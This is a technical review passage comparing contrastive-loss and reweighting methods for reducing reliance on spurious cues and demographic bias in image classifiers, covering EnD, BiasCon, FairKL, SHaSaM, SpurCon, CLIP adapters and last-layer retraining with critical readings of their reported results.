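The method needs no group labels and no sentences that break the correlation, but the cue must be a word that the first classifier uses and that can be deleted without damaging the rest of the text. The method would not remove a cue such as a review's length or style. In bird photographs, the equivalent of deleting a word is replacing the background, which requires knowing that the background is the cue.

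## Can the loss be rewritten so that the cue stops mattering?

Correct-N-Contrast and PruSC change which examples the network compares. Other methods rewrite the loss, or add a penalty to it, to treat same-cue and cross-cue examples differently. Most of them need a cue label for every training image, so they can be compared fairly with Group DRO, which also needs these labels, but not with Just Train Twice.

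With a mallard on a lake as the anchor, the main methods differ in what they do to the four kinds of image around it:

| Method | Pelican on a lake | Gull in a forest | Sparrow on a lake | Sparrow in a forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, ε-SupInfoNCE | pull | pull | push | push |
| EnD | push | pull | push | no effect |
| BiasCon | push | pull | push | push |
| FairKL | match with the gull | match with the pelican | match with the forest sparrow | match with the lake sparrow |

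### EnD and BiasCon

EnD is a penalty on top of cross-entropy, from Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*. Apart from details of weighting, it is

$$\alpha\,\underset{\text{same cue}}{\text{mean}}\,|s(x,x')|\;+\;\beta\Bigl(1-\underset{\text{same class, cross-cue}}{\text{mean}}\,s(x,x')\Bigr),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The first term pushes images with the same cue towards right angles, whatever their class. The second pulls together images of one class that differ in the cue.

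The first term alone doesn't distinguish a good encoder from a bad one. Suppose one encoder represents only the bird and another represents only the background, and each maps images to two opposite points on the sphere. Images with the same background then have a similarity of 1 or −1 under both encoders, so the first term has its maximum value of 1 for both. The second term is 0 for the bird encoder and 2 for the background encoder. An ablation on Biased-MNIST at a 99.7% correlation is consistent with this. Accuracy was 33.4% without the penalty, 45.7% with the first term, 75.4% with the second and 83.7% with both.

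In the appendix to their own paper, Hong and Yang (2021) object that the first term keeps penalizing the network after it has stopped using the cue. When the cue nearly always matches the label, most images that share a cue also share a class. In Biased-MNIST at 99.9% correlation, about 99.8% of same-colour pairs show the same digit, so the term mostly pushes apart images of the same class.

BiasCon is the alternative from Hong and Yang, in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*. It keeps SupCon's formula but narrows the set of positives:

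$$-\frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{p\in J(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}.$$

$J(i)$ contains only the cross-cue positives, while $A(i)$ still contains every other image in the batch. The pelican on a lake and the second copy of the mallard's own photograph therefore both count as negatives for the mallard. Hong and Yang add a cross-entropy term to keep such images in the same class. On Biased-MNIST, they also draw images with rare cues up to ten times as often, because many batches would otherwise contain no positives.

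They argue that the objection to EnD does not apply to BiasCon, because BiasCon's loss vanishes once same-cue images are no closer than cross-cue ones. That is true only as the temperature approaches zero. At their temperature of 0.07, an encoder that maps each class to a single point has a loss of 2.94 on the earlier batch, which has 19 majority images and one minority image per class. The loss falls to 0.54 if the encoder instead spreads the 19 majority images around the minority image, with a similarity of 0.5 to it and 0.25 to one another. Minimizing BiasCon's loss therefore pushes the network to make cross-cue images closer than same-cue ones, rather than equally close.

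This needn't hurt classification. On Biased-MNIST with a 99.9% correlation between cue and label, Hong and Yang report accuracies of 94.5% for BiasCon, 59.5% for EnD and 11.8% for cross-entropy. But they also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images in the contrastive batch, which alters the cue itself. When Barbano and colleagues ran BiasCon without these changes or the oversampling, it reached 15.1%. That figure is hard to reconcile with Hong and Yang's statement that BiasCon still beats EnD at high correlations without altered copies or oversampling. The two groups used different temperatures and batch sizes, and nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy, so it is unclear how much of the 94.5% comes from the loss.

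### Two variants of BiasCon

Hong and Yang also tested BiasBal, a correction to cross-entropy that uses no pairs. During training it adds $\log p(y\mid b)$ to the network's score for class $y$, where $p(y\mid b)$ is the share of class $y$ among training images with cue $b$. In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds, so an image with that background gets $\log 0.85$ added to its waterbird score and $\log 0.15$ to its landbird score. Because these additions already account for the link between background and label, the network has to learn the rest from the bird. The classifier leaves them out on new images.

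BiasBal reached 76.8% on Biased-MNIST at 99.9%, well below BiasCon. On photographs of faces, it matched or beat BiasCon in three of four tests. The largest difference was in recognizing gender when age was the cue, where BiasBal scored 78.8% and BiasCon 75.7%. A small change to cross-entropy can therefore achieve much of what BiasCon does on faces, given the same labels.

The second variant, SoftCon, does not need cue labels. It first trains a small network that can detect only the cue. If the cue is colour, for instance, the network's filters can cover a single pixel, so that they register colour but not shape. SoftCon then treats all images of a class as positives, but weights each pair by how far apart the small network places them, so pairs with different colours count a lot and pairs with the same colour hardly count. It reached 65.0% at 99.9%. The user still has to know what sort of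 feature the cue is to design the small network, and it is not obvious what network would detect lakes but not ducks.

### Matching distances with FairKL

Barbano and colleagues start from the margin condition that also underlies SupCon. Applying it to each positive separately gives their loss ε-SupInfoNCE:

$$-\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{s_p}}{e^{s_p-\epsilon}+\sum_{n}e^{s_n}}.$$

Here $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the anchor's similarities to a positive and a negative. The loss drops SupCon's requirement that all positives be equally similar to the anchor, but it still allows every same-cue positive to be closer to the anchor than any cross-cue positive.

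To rule this out completely, every cross-cue positive would have to be exactly as far from the anchor as every same-cue positive. Barbano and colleagues consider that too strict and require only that the two sets of distances have the same distribution. They treat both as normal distributions, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ for same-cue and cross-cue examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the average of the log-ratio of the two densities over the same-cue distances $d$:

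$$\log\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_s}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(d-\mu_c)^2]}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac12.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[(d-\mu_c)^2]=\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2$, this becomes

$$D=\log\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_s}+\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac12,$$

which is zero only if both the means and the variances agree. FairKL adds this penalty for the positives and the same penalty for the negatives.

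The variances matter because distances with equal means can still reveal the background. Suppose the mallard's distances to two waterbirds on water are 0.9 and 1.1, and its distances to two waterbirds on land are 0.5 and 1.5. Both pairs average 1.0, so a penalty on the difference in means would be zero. Yet the distances alone are enough to sort these images by background, since only those between 0.8 and 1.2 are on water. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, which gives $D=1.13$. If the distances for many images followed normal distributions with these means and standard deviations, and half the images were on each background, the best guess of the background from a single distance would be right about 82% of the time.

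Barbano and colleagues argue that EnD amounts to a condition on the means only. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 2% of images breaking the correlation, FairKL reached 39.9% using the means alone and 41.5% using the variances as well, a small gain.

The divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the two standard deviations would raise $D$ from 1.13 to 10.4. Same-cue positives usually have the smaller standard deviation, as they did in the paper's measurements during training, and the penalty is mild in that case. Barbano and colleagues mention a symmetric version that adds the divergences in both directions.

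### How much of the gain comes from the penalty?

On Biased-MNIST at 99.9%, Barbano and colleagues combined FairKL with three different losses:

| Main loss | Without FairKL | With FairKL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 79.9% | 68.1 |
| ε-SupCon | 24.4% | 89.5% | 65.1 |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2% | 90.5% | 57.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the FairKL penalty. Cross-entropy with FairKL does far better than either contrastive loss without it. When the penalty is used, replacing cross-entropy with a contrastive loss adds about ten points, and the choice between the two contrastive losses makes no clear difference.

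The result depends heavily on tuning. The run that reached 90.5% accuracy used a weight of 0.75 for the penalty and 0.03 for the contrastive loss. A separate test at 99.9% correlation used a penalty weight of 0.5 and no margin. Raising the contrastive loss's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in that test lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 31.6%, which is no better than the accuracy of ε-SupInfoNCE without FairKL. The best weight also changed with the strength of the correlation, which a user may not know.

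Barbano and colleagues describe their Biased-MNIST results as the best in their comparison, but they leave out the 94.5% that Hong and Yang had published for BiasCon at 99.9% correlation. They had a reason to leave it out, because FairKL reached its figure without altering the colours. FairKL is therefore the strongest method only among those that leave the cue untouched in the images.

The margins are much smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and bFFHQ. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes goes with one kind of image corruption, such as frost or excess brightness. In bFFHQ, a set of faces, most of the women are young and most of the men are older. The strongest competitor is DFA (Jungsoo Lee and colleagues, 2021), which recombines class and cue features from different images inside the network.

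| Dataset | Exceptions | Ordinary training | DFA | ε-SupInfoNCE with FairKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1% | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 51.1% | 50.7% |
| bFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |

FairKL is clearly ahead only where exceptions are rarest, and even there it misclassifies two thirds of the images. A background colour is easy to isolate, and digits are easy to learn once it is gone. With natural images, removing the cue leaves the harder problem of learning the class from few varied examples. Cue labels also don't guarantee a gain. EnD uses them too, but in the same comparison it scored 19.4% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, which is lower than ordinary training.

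FairKL used cue labels in all of these experiments except the one on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the cue is texture. There Barbano and colleagues used a network that sees only small patches to estimate how similar two textures are, and weighted the distances accordingly. Averaged over textures, FairKL's accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 94.1% for SoftCon and 92.7% for ordinary training. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary networks get wrong, FairKL reached 35.7%, SoftCon 34.1% and ordinary training 30.5%.

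### When the cue is a protected attribute

Research on fairness uses the same losses for a different reason. The cue is an attribute such as gender, age or ethnicity, and the aim is to keep errors from depending on it. The usual measure is equalized odds, the gap between groups in rates of true and false positives. A gap of zero means that, within each class, the classifier is equally accurate for every group.

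In 2022 Sungho Park and colleagues introduced the Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss (FSCL), which compares an anchor with negatives that share its protected attribute, so that the attribute can't help tell them apart. *SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) builds on this idea by selecting hard examples before computing the loss. For each batch it picks 16 varied anchors that share a class and attribute. It then adds 16 positives with the other attribute that look least like the anchors, and 16 negatives with the same attribute that look most like them.

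Their loss then goes through the images in the batch. Let $s_A$, $s_P$ and $s_N$ be an image's similarity to its nearest anchor, positive and negative. Up to a constant, the image contributes

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\min(s_A,s_N)-s_P\bigr).$$

An image with $s_A=0.8$, $s_N=0.6$ and $s_P=0.5$ adds a penalty of 0.1 because it links the anchors more closely to the negatives than to the positives. Moving a positive closer until $s_P$ reaches 0.6 removes the penalty.

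The table averages their eight tests on CelebA. In each test, a ResNet-18 predicts an attribute such as "attractive" or "big nose", and the protected attribute is gender, age or both. The FSCL figures come from Majee and Iyer's own implementation.

| Loss | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.6 | 81.0% |
| SupCon | 19.8 | 81.5% |
| FSCL | 6.6 | 80.0% |
| SHaSaM | 5.5 | 81.8% |

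Plain SupCon was less fair than cross-entropy in five of the eight tests, further evidence that a contrastive loss alone does not remove a cue. FSCL cut the gap by two thirds, and SHaSaM improved slightly on FSCL.

In the ablation, the choice of comparisons inside the loss reduced the gap much more than balanced batches did, although balanced batches may explain much of Correct-N-Contrast's success. With attractiveness as the class and gender as the attribute, giving SupCon the selected, balanced batches lowered its gap only from 30.5 to 24.6. FSCL and SHaSaM's loss had gaps of 6.5 and 5.7 with randomly chosen examples. When age was the attribute, SHaSaM's loss was even slightly fairer with random examples than with the selected ones.

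This approach is harder to apply to face recognition. The classes are individual people, and a person normally belongs to one ethnic group, so two photographs of the same person never differ in the cue, and only the negatives can be chosen. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) adds SupCon to ArcFace and compares three sets of negatives: all other people in the batch, only people of the anchor's ethnic group, or only the ten most similar people of that group.

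The unfairness index measures how unequally false matches fall on demographic groups. It is 0 if every group has the same false match rate and 1 if a single group has all the false matches. The table has two columns for each test set (RFW, BFW and VGGFace2), one for a smaller network and one for a larger network. The groups are four ethnicities in RFW, and combinations of ethnicity and gender in BFW and VGGFace2.

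| Negatives | RFW, smaller | RFW, larger | BFW, smaller | BFW, larger | VGGFace2, smaller | VGGFace2, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ArcFace alone) | 0.637 | 0.879 | 0.440 | 0.641 | 0.789 | 0.865 |
| Everyone | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.546 | 0.377 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| Same group | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.545 | 0.546 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Ten hardest in group | 0.577 | 0.637 | 0.418 | 0.344 | 0.767 | 0.798 |

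Only the hardest negatives lower the index in every column. Linghu and colleagues attribute this to the very strict thresholds of face recognition systems. At those thresholds, false matches come from the few most similar pairs of strangers, and the hardest negatives are such pairs.

The RFW figures are less reliable than their three decimals suggest. All of them lie very close to multiples of 1/33, the pattern the formula produces when four equally large groups have only eleven false matches in total. Moving one false match from the worst group to the second worst changes the index by 0.06, which is the entire advantage of the hardest negatives over ArcFace on the smaller network. VGGFace2 involves far more comparisons, and the improvements there are a modest 0.02 and 0.07.

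### Does SupCon take shortcuts through the labels?

Deng and Yang designed their context-enriched loss, ConTeX, to prevent the shortcuts that they blame on SupCon's use of labels. It has two parts. The first removes the other positives from SupCon's denominator:

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{n\in N(i)}e^{s_{in}/\tau}}.$$

Apart from scaling, this is ε-SupInfoNCE with an infinite margin. The second part pulls the two altered copies of an image together and pushes all other images away, including those of the same class. The parts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

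Deng and Yang computed a self-supervised loss on trained encoders to show that SupCon takes shortcuts. This loss is high when two copies of an image are no closer to each other than to other images. On CIFAR-10 test images, it was 6.05 for SupCon and 3.66 for ConTeX. But the second part of ConTeX's training loss is almost the same quantity, so a lower value is expected. A high value also needn't indicate a shortcut. An encoder that recognized all ten classes perfectly and put each at a single point would have a loss of about 6.0 with batches of 2,048 images, the size used in training, because each image would coincide with some 400 others. The measurement therefore mostly detects class collapse, which would also explain why the difference nearly vanishes on ImageNet (1.18 against 1.16), where a batch holds only one or two images per class.

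A second test, which measured transfer to new datasets, gives stronger support for ConTeX. After training on ImageNet and fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in more than 200 categories, ConTeX reached 76.8% and SupCon 68.5%. The gains on three other datasets were below two points. Better transfer suggests that the encoder kept more features, but those features could include spurious cues.

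The ConTeX paper does not compare ConTeX with plain SupCon on data with a known cue, which would be the direct test. Its headline gain of 22.9 points over "original contrastive loss functions" on Biased-MNIST matches the gap between ConTeX (90.4%) and BiasCon (67.5%) at a 99.97% correlation. BiasCon is already a modified loss, and both methods used cue labels there. ConTeX led by about two points at a 99.9% correlation, and BiasCon was marginally ahead at 99.5%.

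The image alterations also make the results harder to interpret. Deng and Yang describe shifting hues and turning a fifth of the images grey. If they did this on Biased-MNIST, two copies of a digit would often have different background colours, and the loss term that pulls the copies together would teach the network to ignore colour. But two copies of a mallard photographed in front of a lake would both still show water, and the same term would reward the network for representing it. ConTeX may well be a better loss than SupCon, but the experiments don't establish that labels cause the shortcuts.

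### What invariance costs

A cue often carries real information. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, and a network that ignores the background discards that information. How much it discards depends first on the kind of invariance the loss imposes.

Suppose that half the images are on water, and that 95% of those show waterbirds, while 95% of the images on land show landbirds. If the embedding contained no information about the background, the classifier would have to predict "waterbird" equally often on water and on land. A perfect classifier would predict it for 95% of the images on water and 5% of those on land, so requiring equal rates limits accuracy to at most 55%. Requiring the embedding to be invariant to the background only within each class imposes no such limit, because a perfect classifier can satisfy it. BiasCon, FairKL, FSCL and Correct-N-Contrast are all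 designed to achieve this weaker invariance, whereas the adversarial method that did so badly in Zhang and colleagues' test on Waterbirds was designed to remove all information about the background.

Hong and Yang's figures imply that even the weaker kind lowers accuracy on images that follow the correlation, though they write that their methods do not. They report accuracy averaged over all groups and accuracy on the groups that break the correlation. If the average weights all four groups equally, as this metric usually requires, subtraction gives the accuracy on the other two. The table does this for UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with gender as the class and age as the cue. The last column assumes that nine in ten new faces follow the correlation, as in training.

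| Method | Break the correlation | Follow the correlation | Average at 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| BiasCon | 61.7% | 89.7% | 86.9% |
| BiasBal | 76.7% | 80.9% | 80.5% |

The more a method helps the exceptions here, the less accurate it is for everyone else. If new data resembled the training data, ordinary training would be the most accurate choice on UTKFace by a wide margin. On CelebA, BiasCon lost less accuracy, about four points for blond hair and three for heavy make-up. The trade is milder for FSCL, which was less accurate than SupCon in all eight of Majee and Iyer's tests, by 1.5 points on average. SHaSaM was more accurate than SupCon in five of the eight, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Linghu and colleagues note that in face recognition, removing demographic information from embeddings often lowers overall performance, because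 that information helps to tell people apart.

Sometimes the cue predicts the class so weakly that removing it doesn't lower accuracy. Tartaglione and colleagues trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 898 chest X-rays from two Italian hospitals. About two thirds of the patients at one hospital had the disease, and fewer than a third at the other, so the network could partly rely on recognizing the hospital. EnD needed only the hospital's name as a cue label, not knowledge of which features of the scan revealed the hospital. At the first hospital, the share of healthy patients correctly identified rose from 59% to 76%, while the share of COVID-19 patients detected fell from 70% to 68%. Weighted by each hospital's mix of patients, accuracy rose from about 66% to 71% at the first and from 78% to 80% at the second. The test sets had only around 135 images each, so the smaller of these gains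 could be chance.

BiasBal lets users decide after training whether to use the cue. Its derivation implies that adding $\log p(y\mid b)$ back to the scores gives the right predictions for data with the training set's correlation. For example, if the model gives a 60% probability of a waterbird based on the bird alone, adding the Waterbirds correction for a water background raises this to 90%, and the correction for land lowers it to 2%. Users can include the correction if they trust the correlation in a new setting and know the cue for each image, and leave it out otherwise.

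## Do contrastive methods beat simpler remedies on pretrained models?

Many classifiers now start from a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP, which stays frozen while a small module learns from its embeddings. The encoder processes each image only once, so training takes little compute, and this approach works even when a company sells access to the embeddings but not to the network. In this setting, a very simple alternative to a contrastive loss is a linear head trained with more weight on images from small groups.

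### What goes wrong with a frozen encoder

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. It embeds the image and a short text for each class, such as "photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) tested eleven pretrained models on nine benchmarks with this zero-shot method. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy reached 80.7 points. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP had 92.2% average accuracy and 36.6% worst-group accuracy.

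Training on the embeddings with cross-entropy doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, a linear head lowered it to 7.9%, while an adapter, a two-layer network that transforms the embedding before CLIP compares it with the class texts, raised it to 60.8%. On CelebA, both lowered it, from 74.0% with zero-shot classification to 36.1% with the adapter and 11.9% with the linear head.

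### Contrastive Adapters

Zhang and Ré's remedy adds a contrastive loss to the adapter's training. It follows the same idea as Correct-N-Contrast, with zero-shot CLIP in place of the first network:

- An anchor is an image that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies.
- Its positives are images of the same class that CLIP classifies correctly.
- Its negatives are the images of other classes that lie closest to it in CLIP's embedding.

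The contrastive term has the form of ε-SupInfoNCE without a margin. Zhang and Ré combine it with cross-entropy on batches with equal numbers of misclassified and correctly classified images, so the method also reweights the data.

Contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification on the nine benchmarks. This comparison favors the contrastive adapters, because the zero-shot classifier never uses the training labels. On Living-17, the smaller CLIP model improved by 56.0 points, from 6.0% to 62.0%, but an ordinary adapter reached 70.7%.

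Living-17 also has no spurious cue like the one in Waterbirds. Its groups are subtypes of a class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes, and contain almost equal numbers of images. In CIFAR-10.02, another of the nine datasets, the groups are two collections of photographs. The ablation separates the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the choice of examples, and shows how much the benefit depends on the dataset. The figures are worst-group accuracies with the smaller CLIP model.

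| Adapter training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Chosen examples, no contrastive loss | 56.3% | 84.5% | 58.7% | 58.5% |
| Contrastive loss, random examples | 75.2% | 51.4% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Both | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

On CelebA, most of the gain comes from the choice of examples, and the contrastive loss adds another 5.5 points. On Waterbirds, the contrastive loss adds 27.4 points when the adapter and chosen examples are held fixed, which is the clearest evidence in this literature that the loss itself can help on frozen embeddings. On the two datasets without a spurious cue, ordinary training performs best.

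Zhang and Ré also fitted reweighted linear heads to the same embeddings, treating CLIP's zero-shot errors as the minority group. On CelebA, the best of these heads came within a point of the contrastive adapter with both the smaller CLIP model and a larger one. On Waterbirds, they trailed the adapter by about 20 points.

Poor guesses about the groups may explain much of the difference on Waterbirds. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2025) measured how well CLIP's zero-shot errors identify the worst group in the training set, waterbirds on land. The errors included 26 of the group's 56 images (46.4%), but only 15.6% of the errors came from that group. A head that gives the misclassified images extra weight therefore mostly emphasizes images from other groups.

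Zhu and colleagues guess the groups more accurately and use no contrastive loss. They remove the directions of CLIP's text embeddings for the class names from each image embedding, then train a classifier on what remains. Because this removes much of the class feature, the classifier relies more on the background. They flag the images it misclassifies, which included 80.4% of the worst group, and 44.3% of the flagged images came from that group. They then train a linear classifier to predict the guessed groups, correcting for group size, and add up the weights of the groups in each class to get the final head. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that use no group labels in training.

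*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) tunes CLIP's prompt instead of training an adapter. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 81.2% with the smaller CLIP and 86.5% with the larger one, close to the 83.7% and 86.9% of Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapters. On CelebA, it matched the adapters with the smaller CLIP and beat them by almost four points with the larger one. It used no group labels, even for validation, whereas Zhang and Ré used group labels to choose their settings.

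### SpurCon

SpurCon, from Nadir and colleagues, gets better information about the cue by having a person label it in ten images from each group, or 40 in all for a dataset with four groups. It averages the embeddings of the labeled images that share a cue value, then gives every other image the cue value whose average is closest. Random guessing would score 50%, and these guesses scored 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC 2020, where the cue is a ruler beside the skin lesion.

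A small network then remaps the frozen embeddings. It trains with a version of SupCon that divides the anchor's positives into three sets, using an identity label as well as the class and the cue. In medical data the identity is the patient, and in Waterbirds it is the species. The loss for anchor $i$ is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}},$$

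with weights $\alpha$ of 4, 2 and 1. Each set has its own average, so a rare kind of positive keeps its full weight. The table shows this for a mallard on a lake, with invented numbers of positives.

| Positive | Set weight $\alpha$ | Number in batch | Share of each in SupCon | Share of each in SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on land | 4 | 1 | 5% | 57% |
| Another mallard on water | 2 | 3 | 5% | 9.5% |
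| Waterbird of another species | 1 | 16 | 5% | 0.9% |

In SpurCon, the one mallard on land gets more weight than all the other positives combined. But a gull in a forest gets the lowest weight, because it is a different species. The method works best when the same patient or species appears both with and without the cue, as when a patient has X-rays from before and after getting a chest tube.

Nadir and colleagues tested the weights on generated images of shapes with one or two holes, where a striped or dotted background matched the class 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with plain SupCon and 80.7% with the highest weight on same-identity, cross-cue pairs. Equal weights for the three sets gave only 60.3%, even though those pairs already get a third of the total weight, compared with more than half under weights of 4, 2 and 1.

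### SpurCon and a reweighted logistic regression

After the contrastive stage, SpurCon fits a logistic regression to the remapped embeddings. The simplest alternative skips that stage and fits the logistic regression to the frozen embeddings, weighting each image in inverse proportion to the size of its guessed group. If the guesses were perfect, an image of a waterbird on land would get 62 times the weight of an image of a landbird on land.

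| Method | Encoder | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Frozen CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Reweighted logistic regression | Same | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | Same | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Contrastive Adapters | Frozen CLIP | 77.7% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Trained ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Last-layer retraining, guessed groups | Trained ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

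Reweighting accounts for about 73% of SpurCon's total gain over plain logistic regression on Waterbirds, 95% on CheXpert and 90% on ISIC. The contrastive stage adds 7.7, 2.0 and 6.4 points, respectively.

The gain on Waterbirds is the most convincing, because average accuracy also rose, from 88.6% to 94.5%. However, SpurCon had species labels on this dataset and the logistic regression did not. Each species is either a waterbird or a landbird, so species labels are a finer version of the class labels and could help even a method without a contrastive loss. SpurCon's remapping network is also more flexible than a linear head. Comparing SpurCon with a small network trained with reweighted cross-entropy, with species as an additional label, would show how much of the gain depends on the contrastive loss.

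On CheXpert, SpurCon uses the same group weights in its final logistic regression, so the 2.0-point difference comes from the remapping alone. That difference may be mostly noise. Even in the largest of the four test groups, which has 844 scans, an accuracy near 71% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. However, testing both methods on the same scans makes the difference between them somewhat more reliable.

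ISIC is a poor test of how well methods handle spurious cues. Only 1.8% of the test images show cancer, so a classifier that labeled every lesion harmless would match the ordinary logistic regression's average of 98.2%. The ruler is also a weak cue, appearing in about 24% of the images of cancerous lesions in the training and validation data and 13% of the images of harmless ones. Much of the improvement from 0% to 58.6% probably comes from balancing the classes.

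The weights that helped on the generated images hardly matter on ISIC, where raising the largest weight from 4 to 50,000 changed worst-group validation accuracy by only 0.2 points. Nadir and colleagues take this as robustness to tuning. It could also mean that the special pairs contribute little, because on the two medical datasets the researchers fill batches by group and don't try to bring scans of the same patient together.

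SpurCon tolerates some label errors. Its worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 64.0% when a tenth of the 40 hand-labelled images were mislabelled. It was 54.7% when a fifth of the guessed labels were wrong, below the 58.6% that the reweighted logistic regression reached with uncorrupted guesses.

Contrastive Adapters did worse than the reweighted logistic regression on all three datasets, but the medical comparison is unfair because Nadir and colleagues gave the adapters CLIP embeddings, while SpurCon and the logistic regression used BiomedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on biomedical images. On Waterbirds, the 1.7-point gap is much smaller than the adapters' 4.8-point variation between runs. Zhang and Ré's own figure with the larger CLIP, 86.9%, is practically the same as SpurCon's.

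### Last-layer retraining

Deep Feature Reweighting, from Kirichenko and colleagues, trains a network with ERM, then discards the linear head and fits a new one to a small set in which all groups are equally large. To build this set, Kirichenko and colleagues keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. They fit a logistic regression to each of ten such samples and average the weights. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights helps remove unneeded features from the head, and its strength is the only setting to tune.

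Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head without any contrastive training and reached worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are 4.4 points above Correct-N-Contrast on Waterbirds, 1.2 points above it on CivilComments and half a point below it on CelebA. But they trained the head using the validation set's group labels, which Correct-N-Contrast uses only to choose settings. They argue that anyone who has such labels should use them for training too.

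Last-layer retraining seems to help because of the group balance of the retraining set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the new head was no better than the old one when the retraining set had the same group balance as the training set. They had first suspected that class collapse on the training images spoils the original head, and that new images, which haven't collapsed, allow a better one. Their experiments didn't support this, as collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on four standard benchmarks.

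Some versions of last-layer retraining work without group labels because they balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives a held-out image of class $y$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-\gamma p}}{n_y},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, $n_y$ is the number of held-out images in the class, and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma=4$, an image with $p=0.1$ counts 35 times as much as one of the same class with $p=0.99$. Most minority images have a low $p$, so they gain weight.

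A retrained head can only use the features the encoder provides. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious cues. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture by retraining its head on images whose textures an algorithm had replaced. The share of decisions that followed shape rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network is trained on such images.

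### How much depends on pretraining?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare encoders. They trained networks in different ways, fitted a new head to each on group-balanced data, and attributed the remaining differences to the features. On Waterbirds, the new head raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, no group-robust method they tried improved on ERM by more than one or two points once both had new heads. This is a reason to doubt that changing the training loss improves the encoder much, but it doesn't test SupCon directly, because they didn't include a contrastive method.

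Architecture and pretraining made a much larger difference. With a ResNet-50, the worst-group accuracies after head retraining were as follows.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 86% |
| With class labels | 94% | 88% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised, contrastive) | 85% | 89% |

Pretraining adds up to 38 points on Waterbirds but only two or three on CelebA, whose training set is more than thirty times larger. Contrastive pretraining scores nine points lower than ordinary supervised pretraining on Waterbirds and about the same on CelebA.

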